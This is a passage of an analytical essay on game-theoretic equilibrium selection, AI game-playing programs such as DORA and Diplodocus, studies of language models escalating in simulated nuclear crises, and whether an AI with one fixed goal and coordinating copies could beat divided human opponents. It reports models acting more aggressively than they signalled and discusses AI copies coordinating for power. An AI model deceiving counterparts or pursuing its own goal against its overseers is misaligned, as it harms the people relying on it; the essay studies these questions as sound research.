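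Similar threats can hold many other arrangements in place. If the players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In the game of chicken, B can hold A down to 0 by always mobilising, and A can do the same to B. The two could therefore share the territory equally, A could average 9 and B 1, or they could fight a war every so often and average only 1 each.

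The theorem helps explain how states can keep agreements that no court enforces. But a strategist can't use it to predict which arrangement will emerge, because nearly all of them are consistent with it.

### Proposals for choosing among equilibria

Schelling thought that people often coordinate on a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out for reasons other than its payoffs. He asked pairs of people to name a positive whole number, with a prize if they named the same one, and most chose 1. He held that logic alone cannot show what will stand out, just as it cannot prove that a joke is funny. The 38th parallel may have been a focal point in Korea.

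Focal points seem to work best when the players have no reason to disagree. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports experiments in which people often coordinated on a prominent label when the options paid both players equally. When the payoffs differed even slightly between players, the labels lost much of their effect. Players in chicken have a strong reason to disagree, because each equilibrium in which one yields and the other doesn't pays one player much more than the other.

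John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a general rule, and in 1988 they published a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. It uses two main criteria, which can conflict. Suppose two states are deciding whether to disarm:

| | B disarms | B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays armed | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to disarm, and also for both to stay armed. Mutual disarmament is payoff-dominant, meaning it is better for both players. Staying armed is risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is the safer choice for a player who doesn't know which equilibrium the other expects. If *p* is the chance that B disarms, A should disarm only if 4*p* is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above two-thirds.

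Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, finds their arguments not fully convincing. He and Hans Carlsson showed that players who see the payoffs with slight errors end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium instead. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), systems that learn independently and with some noise also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium when there are two players with two choices each. Two such systems could remain armed permanently even though both would gain from disarming. Predicting which equilibrium a learning method will reach in larger games is still an open problem.

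The 1988 theory requires players in identical positions to behave identically, so in chicken it selects the random equilibrium, an unattractive answer with a 4% chance of war.

People do not reliably follow the theory either. In the experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, yet only half of the participants chose the strategy that led to it. Harsanyi himself later proposed a different approach in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), ranking equilibria by how likely the players' incentives make each of them. No proposal has won general acceptance, and a player who follows one gains little unless the others follow it too.

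### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit usually needs support from another unit to dislodge an enemy, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

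In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA for this version by self-play, without any human games. On each turn DORA picks a set of promising orders for every player, estimates where each combination would lead, and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. It plays its part of that equilibrium and uses the result to improve its estimates.

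The first test of DORA used a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA's average score was 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria.

With seven players, the same method gave very different results. The researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, each copy would average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

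| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Similar program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Similar program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible equilibria. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on which unit will advance and which will support it, and their orders must match exactly. Either choice works if everyone expects it. A program that has learned one convention will fail among players who use the other, however well it calculates.

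Facing six copies that share the same habits might put any outsider at a disadvantage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the program that started from human play did very well as an outsider among SearchBots. The two DORA runs are stronger evidence. They used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each scored far below an equal share when it played against copies of the other.

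The seven-player game is also zero-sum, since the scores always add up to the same total. The minimax theorem does not help because there are more than two players. Any two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so each needs to know what its possible partners will do.

### Anchoring a program to human play

The 2022 paper kept self-play but penalised the program for straying from human habits. At each turn, its new program, Diplodocus, looked for orders that maximised

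expected score − λ · *D*,

where *D* measures how far its choice of orders departs from the predictions of a model trained on human games. A large λ makes the program imitate people, and a small one lets it play for points. During training, Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of λ values, as if some followed habit and others calculated more. It then played with a low λ itself.

The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

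| Program | Average score | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained to beat imitations of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Three human experts studied the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot.

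Reward-driven learning therefore worked despite many equilibria once it was given evidence of which conventions people use. Diplomacy supplied plenty of that evidence, and the researchers could set aside about 630 human games just to check their predictions. Wars provide far fewer examples, and the older ones reveal little about today's conventions.

### What "superhuman" can mean

DORA beat top players at the two-player variant, but a program trained solely to beat DORA won about 90% of their games, or 86% when DORA searched harder for good orders. A program can therefore beat the best people and still be far from optimal.

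In seven-player Diplomacy, the ranking of programs depends on who else is playing. A single copy of DORA gets mediocre results among human players, but six copies easily beat a single SearchBot. The tournament ranked players with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. For two players, Elo converts the difference between their ratings into an expected score, so a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%. Reward models use the same kind of formula to predict human choices. The Diplomacy version extends Elo to seven players and adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for the country each player was assigned, since some starting positions are better than others.

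A rating of this kind measures performance against a particular group of opponents. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always chooses rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so their ratings are equal. If a second scissors player joins, the rock player will have the highest rating without having changed strategy.

Shoham and colleagues argue that researchers should say which problem their learning method is meant to solve. Some researchers want to calculate equilibria, describe how people learn, or find learning methods that are in equilibrium with one another. Others want to coordinate a team or earn a high reward against a chosen class of opponents. For that last purpose, reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. Under a standard from Shoham and colleagues' own research, a program should do nearly as well as possible against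 the chosen opponents, get at least its guaranteed payoff against anyone else, and do well against copies of itself.

Someone who claims that an AI is a superhuman strategist could meet that standard by naming the opponents, such as today's governments and their advisers. The claim would then need revising whenever those governments changed their behavior, perhaps because they had started using the same AI.

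The lack of a single best strategy in these games doesn't prevent an AI from outdoing human strategists, who don't have one either. But it means self-play alone can't be relied on to produce such an AI, although it did in chess.

### Language models and exact yardsticks

Language models have begun to do well in games where researchers can calculate an equilibrium. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play against the exact equilibrium in 27 games, and one appeared to match it. Most of the benchmark's other 23 games are too large to solve on one machine. Having the models play each other is the only practical test for the games that best separate strong models from weak ones, and this again measures each model against a population of opponents.

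Training also helps. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on games with two or three choices per player and tested them on unfamiliar games with five to seven. Before training, the models came close to an equilibrium in 2% of the larger games. Models trained on worked solutions did so in 61%. Models rewarded only for getting close to an equilibrium, and never shown one, averaged 37%.

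In chicken, however, that reward would be the same for the equilibrium in which A yields and the one in which B yields, so the system would not learn from it which equilibrium its opponent expects.

### Whether a capable player can choose the equilibrium

A capable player could bring about the equilibrium it wants by talking to the other side, committing to a strategy or moving first, so it might not need to guess.

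Talking works well when both sides want to coordinate. Two Diplomacy players who could exchange messages would agree on which unit should attack. They would still need a common language. A program trained only with copies of itself would almost certainly not invent English, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, but a language model can already use it.

Talk helps less when interests conflict. In the disarmament game, a state that plans to stay armed gets 3 instead of 2 if the other disarms, so it would promise to disarm whatever it intended. Van Damme reports Robert Aumann's conclusion that such promises cannot create trust where none exists. In chicken, both sides would announce that they were going to mobilise. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, nobody has mapped the full range of strategies open to language models that negotiate in words, so an equilibrium calculated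 from a sample of strategies may reveal little about the rest.

Moving first is more powerful. If A mobilises visibly and cannot reverse it, B's best reply is to refrain, and A gets its preferred equilibrium. But B may be trying to do the same thing. Suppose that if only one side rushes to commit, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, they share the territory. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first, except that with probability *q* they commit at the same moment and go to war. Rushing against a rival that also rushes is then worth

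5(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 5 − 25*q*,

while holding back is worth 0. When *q* is below 20%, rushing pays whatever the other side does. If *q* is 10%, each side expects 2.5, half of what both would get by holding back, and one dispute in ten ends in war. The ability to commit lets a player choose the equilibrium if it is the only one that has it, or is reliably faster. Two equally capable AI systems would be back in a contest that both could lose.

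A patient player can also teach its opponent to reply in a way that benefits them both. Shoham and colleagues give an example in which one move always earns a player 1 more than the alternative, whatever the opponent does. If the player makes that move every time, the opponent learns a reply that leaves the player with 2 a round. If the player keeps making the other move, the opponent learns a different reply, and the player gets 3. The opponent also gains, getting 2 instead of 1, but a system that considered only the reward from each round would never discover this outcome.

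Teaching an opponent takes many rounds, and the opponent must be watching and willing to adapt. Governments that deal with each other for decades may have enough time for this, but if a state accepts a loss to teach its rival a lesson, the rival may learn only that the state gives way.

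## How language models act in crises without an agreed goal

AlphaZero and DORA learned their games from a reward. A general-purpose language model that plays a leader in a nuclear crisis has usually had no training in that contest. It learned to predict human writing, and its developers then trained it to give answers that people or AI judges rate highly. It takes its goal from the prompt, the text that describes the situation. If the prompt leaves the goal vague, the model must rely on ideas about success that it learned from human writing.

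The writing on strategy that models learn from may be one-sided. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy explore threats and resolve, while few authors discuss how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible reason why models escalate, but have not tested it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give a cruder example of a model repeating history. In their Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened in the game.

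### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The fullest study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, called the signal, and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

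Separating signals from actions let Payne measure deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but never adapted to it. GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened, and Gemini did what it had signaled only half the time.

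The program kept score with a number called the territorial balance. Each turn, the balance moved towards the side that had escalated more, and it moved further when the gap between the two actions was bigger. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A side that got five points ahead won at once. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

These crises therefore had a win condition, and every game produced a winner. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns, and the game ended with a balance of −0.48. Payne calls that a stalemate, but one side still won under the rules. The scoring was also zero-sum, so it could not have recorded a gain for both sides, such as the 1962 deal in which the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to take its own out of Turkey.

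The scoring may also help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing, a result Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The mildest action any model took was to return to the line held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to capitulate, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. But under these rules a concession usually lost ground, and several prompts included the warning that backing down would be disastrous. The models were not shown the numbers attached to each action, but they were shown the balance, and GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric".

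### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which both players knew. Half of those 12 ended in an outright win well before the deadline. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
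| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, even as its opponents took its territory. When there was a deadline, it often held back until the end and then attacked opponents who had come to expect restraint. In one scenario, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win the right to mine a whole region. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Claude had predicted another conventional attack. In another game, Claude was almost four points ahead with one turn to go and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

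Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action to that level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the side that struck first would probably survive.

Like the human wargamers Goodman and colleagues described, the models had reason to gamble on the last turn because the game would end before they faced the consequences. A real government that uses a nuclear weapon on the last day of a crisis still has to deal with the aftermath.

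GPT-5.2's behaviour could have changed without its aims changing. Suppose a side rates the harm of losing at 10, and the harm of using a nuclear weapon, which would prevent the loss, at 6. If it is behind in the middle of the game but sees an even chance of recovering by ordinary means, the expected harm of holding back is 5, so it holds back. On the last turn it can no longer recover, so the harm of holding back rises to 10 and it strikes. Payne similarly suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it, but accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training was the cause.

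The samples are very small. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The figure for Claude is the same, but Claude's result adds little independent evidence because three of its four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2.

The scenarios without a deadline also had different stories, about nervous allies and rising powers. Those with a deadline included an enemy about to launch its missiles and an enemy plotting to overthrow the government, where the prompt said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the story around it. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 backed away from escalation in earlier rounds of the missile scenario that did not enforce the deadline. That would suggest that the deadline caused the escalation, but the paper's list of games includes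 no such round.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking a passive opponent as the best outcome, followed by peace, then both sides attacking, then being attacked while passive. War broke out in 65% of 80 games when the prompt said that the number of periods was unknown, and in all 80 games when it said that there were exactly ten. The real maximum was ten in both versions, so only the information differed.

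The standard explanation starts from the tenth and last period, when each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and has no future to protect. Since both sides expect an attack then, neither gains by holding back in the ninth period, or in the eighth, and so on. A known end can therefore cause a war even between evenly matched sides. However, Chupilkin's agents knew exactly how to rank the outcomes, so the test doesn't show how they would act with vague aims.

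### A loser by one standard

Payne writes that the program never specified what the models were ultimately fighting for. Payne assumed they would seek the security of the state, with territory or power as a possible proxy. GPT-5.2 wrote its own objectives, which in a game against itself were to keep its allies' trust while staying well away from nuclear use. Claude, by contrast, accepted a high risk of escalation to avoid looking weak.

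Payne describes GPT-5.2's play without deadlines as "pathologically passive" and against its own strategic interests. That is true if its state wanted territory, but if the state mainly wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 did well. It used them in only 17% of its games without a deadline, while Claude used them in 86% of all its games.

But GPT-5.2's restraint prevented nuclear war only when its opponent was equally restrained. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and the exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Against the other models, it usually gave up the territory and also suffered a nuclear attack, so it failed whether the goal was to hold territory or to avoid nuclear war.

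### Writing the aim into the prompt

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate and were surprised when they didn't. The players represented two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. At first they set their own agendas and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again avoided war. When they then gave that state the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

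League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than something in the models, may cause escalation. They can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. An explicit objective can't be the whole explanation, because Claude escalated in Payne's alliance scenario, which described the stakes without setting a goal. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the format separately.

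An earlier experiment shows that one sentence in a prompt can greatly change how a model acts. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) had a model play the leaders of two invented countries that both claimed a province. The prompt told each leader either to avoid war at all costs or to pursue the national goal even if that meant starting a war. Each leader wrote a plan for the year, and a model acting as referee described what happened.

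| Leaders' instructions | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Both told to avoid war | 1 of 20 |
| One told to avoid war | 4 of 20 |
| Both told to accept war | 14 of 20 |

Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the exact rates seriously, and they did not score who won. But the instructions clearly mattered, and they settled the hardest question in advance by specifying whether each leader should put peace or the province first.

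Changes that leave the goal the same can also affect what models do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a game in which only one state has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion. An appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. The eight included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than the models Payne tested, so this sensitivity did not disappear with the models of early 2026. Developers have since replaced these models as well.

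Touchent also found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to what it would advise a government that told it the crisis was real.

### Studies without a winner

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each country had a history and objectives and chose from 27 actions. The researchers scored the actions from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and no pattern predicted when they would do so.

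In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt this game with a small model and tested simple ways to reduce escalation. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%. That request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

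Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can make a model more cautious, but the score doesn't measure what a country might lose by being cautious. A country that gave up everything it was fighting for could score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game cannot measure whether countries achieved their objectives.

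In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues also avoided choosing a winner, but did so by comparing models with national security experts in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Comparison with experts gives researchers something to measure when there is no right answer, but it can't show that a model is better than the experts, because it only measures how far the model differs from them.

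Jensen and colleagues measured the consistency of language models' answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered about 9,500 versions of them five times each. In one scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. Without being told the state's goal in the war, the model chooses whether the state should do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

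Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons, although fewer than 2% used them. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States.

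Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The models inferred the missing aim from what they had learned about the country.

The disagreement between runs is harder to interpret. The model may have assumed a different aim each time, or it may have kept the same aim and chosen at random between close options. Asking the same questions with the aim spelled out would help to separate the two explanations. If the answers then agreed much more often, the vagueness of the original questions would be the more likely cause.

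### Whether the models question the aim

A human adviser who receives a vague order can ask what it means. The studies gave the models little opportunity to do the same.

| Study | Aim in the prompt | What the researchers scored | Room to question the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues; Elbaum and Panter | Objectives for each country | Escalation | None among the 27 actions |
| Hogan and Brennen | One sentence that ranks peace against the national goal | Whether war broke out | Free text, but no one to ask |
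| Payne | Stakes, and in one scenario a rule for winning | Territory | Private reasoning only |
| Chupilkin | A full ranking of outcomes | Whether and when war broke out | Private reasoning only |
| League and Dawson | None at first, then one side's objective | Whether the sides escalated | Players first set their own |
| Jensen and colleagues | Usually none | Choices and their consistency | "None of the above", in a small check |

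The models mostly adopted an aim and continued playing, and in Payne's study they wrote the aim down. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave itself two competing aims, such as winning back territory and avoiding nuclear use, and had no superior to tell it which mattered more. In one game it kept both aims for 40 turns while its position did not improve.

The models came closest to disputing a question in the study by Jensen and colleagues. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 about other nuclear issues. Their alternatives usually combined the listed options or added conditions, such as joining an arms treaty only if rivals did. In a run without the added option, DeepSeek answered "D" to a question with only three options because it preferred diplomacy, and the researchers recorded a failure. In these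 cases the models rejected the means offered. The models could not ask for more information, and the researchers who reviewed the alternatives did not record whether any model questioned what the state wanted.

None of these studies gave a model conflicting orders from two officials or let it ask its government a question before acting. The experiments in which customers or investors changed their minds come closer, but the new request was clear and the model only had to follow it.

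Researchers could easily build a direct test by giving a model the two lists of war aims that Hegseth and Trump announced on 2 March 2026 and asking it for a plan. They could mark the answer without knowing who had won the war, by checking whether the model noticed that only Trump's list mentioned armed groups abroad and whether it asked which list applied before recommending an irreversible step. They could also deduct marks for each question, since an adviser that queries everything is no use in a crisis.

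## Whether an AI with one fixed goal would beat divided opponents

An AI that brought its own goal to a conflict would not have to ask which official's list of war aims applied. This possibility suggests a reply to the argument about win conditions:

1. An AI could pursue one stable goal, even though people dispute theirs.
2. All its copies would share that goal.
3. Disputes over aims weaken the people who oppose it.
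4. The AI would therefore have an advantage over them.

The reply requires only that the AI has its own standard for winning, which the other side need not share.

The idea is older than today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates individual human brains. Such minds would be easy to copy, and Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Their coordination could make them more dangerous to human values, but it could also help solve global problems. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, restates the general argument that coordination can bring huge gains, and that shared values make it easier and take little effort to build in.

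The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). A large human organisation can rarely give all its members the same purpose, so it spends some of its effort supervising them and loses some when members serve their own interests. Bostrom suggested that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid these problems.

### How consistent models' preferences are

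A stable goal requires at least a consistent ranking of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's and were more opposed to having them changed.

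These models only stated their preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles when they chose which questions to answer. When they chose among occupational tasks, the trend was weak and could have been chance once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

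Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model should never become less willing to choose an outcome because it has improved, but only 59.5% of the seven-version series passed this test across 16 model configurations. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%, so larger models were not always more consistent. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score to 58.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini's to 74.3%.

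The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, and a single small dip is enough to fail a whole series. But the models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, two subjects that people also disagree about and that war aims often involve.

Strategy also requires knowing how strong preferences are, as well as having them in a consistent order. A government that prefers victory to a truce and a truce to defeat can't decide whether to risk the truce for a chance of victory until it knows how strongly it prefers each outcome to the next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the order of models' preferences was fairly stable but the strength of those preferences was not. Some consistency may also come from a rule of thumb. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026),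 Claude models passed a test on choosing between earlier and later rewards by taking the earlier one whenever the time involved was under ten years.

A model also does not necessarily work towards what it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference rankings to some of seven models' choices, and these rankings predicted about 94% of the rest. But using those preferences as incentives did not reliably improve the models' performance.

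The first premise can hold even if an AI develops no preferences of its own, because a developer or user can assign it a goal. Menon and colleagues found that most recent models kept to an assigned goal under pressure to abandon it. Present models are therefore better evidence that an AI can hold a goal someone gives it than that it already has one of its own.

### Inconsistent errors on long tasks

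A war is a long task, and a system might lose track of its goal along the way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail when they attempt the same task repeatedly. They split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, as a system with the wrong goal might. Variance is the tendency to make different mistakes. Incoherence can be measured as variance divided by total error.

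Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or acted on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. As models in one family got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

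*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that people don't normally use "incoherence" to mean the share of error caused by variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so variance causes 40% of its error. If a larger model reduces these to 1 and 2, variance causes 67% of its error, even though its behaviour varies only half as much. In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another maintained that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors was extremely robust.

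The result suggests that greater capability alone is less likely to make an AI pursue a wrong goal consistently. It is weak evidence about whether an AI could keep to a goal in a war, because the main measurements needed tasks with known right answers. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. A system can't fight the same war several times and average the results, but it could draft several plans and compare them before acting.

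### Whether copies would work together

Copies of an AI could have the same goal and still conflict, as King Francis I of France and Emperor Charles V did when both wanted Milan. If the goal is "I should control the computers", each copy has a reason to fight the others. The second premise requires a goal that refers to the same state of the world whichever copy holds it, such as "this company should control the computers".

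Even copies with a common goal may fail to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner, Bob, must guess which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or off, but the players have not agreed on what the light means. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

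GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise always turned on the light. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so if the animals are equally likely, his guesses score zero on average. The model behaved as if its copy would understand the signal, even though it wasn't using the light to distinguish the animals. Gemini 3 Pro did better when paired with itself because it regularly used the light to mean a cat.

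These players couldn't talk to each other, though real copies usually could. Giving both players the same general principles for coordination made them consistently take the guaranteed 5. But a more open-ended test, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), also found poor coordination in teams of identical models. The best team scored 17.5% on coordination at the hardest level, about the same as systems trained for a billion steps.

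In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that separate AI agents cooperated on a large scale outside such tests, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

Copies may also stop sharing a goal as their experiences diverge. Menon and colleagues found that models which resisted direct pressure often drifted from their goal after reading the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. A group of copies would therefore need to check one another's goals, which would require some of the supervision that Bostrom expected them to avoid.

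### Whether open argument loses wars

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies did well in wars between states since 1816, even though their parties, newspapers and voters argue about aims in public. This is evidence against the idea that disputes over aims weaken a state. The table gives the share of wars that each type of government won, leaving out draws.

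| | Democracies | Mixed regimes | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they started the war | 93% | 58% | 60% |
| When they were the target | 63% | 40% | 34% |

Part of their explanation is a selection effect. Democratic leaders are more likely than dictators to lose office after losing a war, so they start only wars that look winnable. Open debate also helps expose bad plans before a war begins.

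Downes (2009) challenged the finding in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*. The 93% figure came from 14 victories in only 15 wars, and the data omitted draws, including the part of the Vietnam War that Downes examined. When Downes reanalysed the data, democracies were not significantly more likely to win. In 1965 American officials knew that escalating in Vietnam would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate. President Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he thought that withdrawal would cause a domestic backlash and destroy his social programme.

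Reiter and Stam replied in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (2009), an exchange with Downes. Reiter later defended the selection argument against Downes's account of Vietnam and against another critic, Desch, who had offered four other wars as counterexamples.

Neither side of this debate found that democracies lose more often. That counts against the third premise in its general form, though regime type is a crude measure of disagreement. Dictatorships have factions too, and the citizens of a democracy under attack may agree on little except that they want their country to survive. Choosing wars carefully also would not help a country that an AI attacked. The second row of the table is more relevant to that case, and democracies had the better record there too.

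### Allies who want different things

Disagreement between allies can save their enemy. By the end of 1761 Prussia was close to defeat by Austria, Russia and France. Then the Russian empress died, and her successor, who admired the Prussian king, made peace. Prussia survived with its territory intact.

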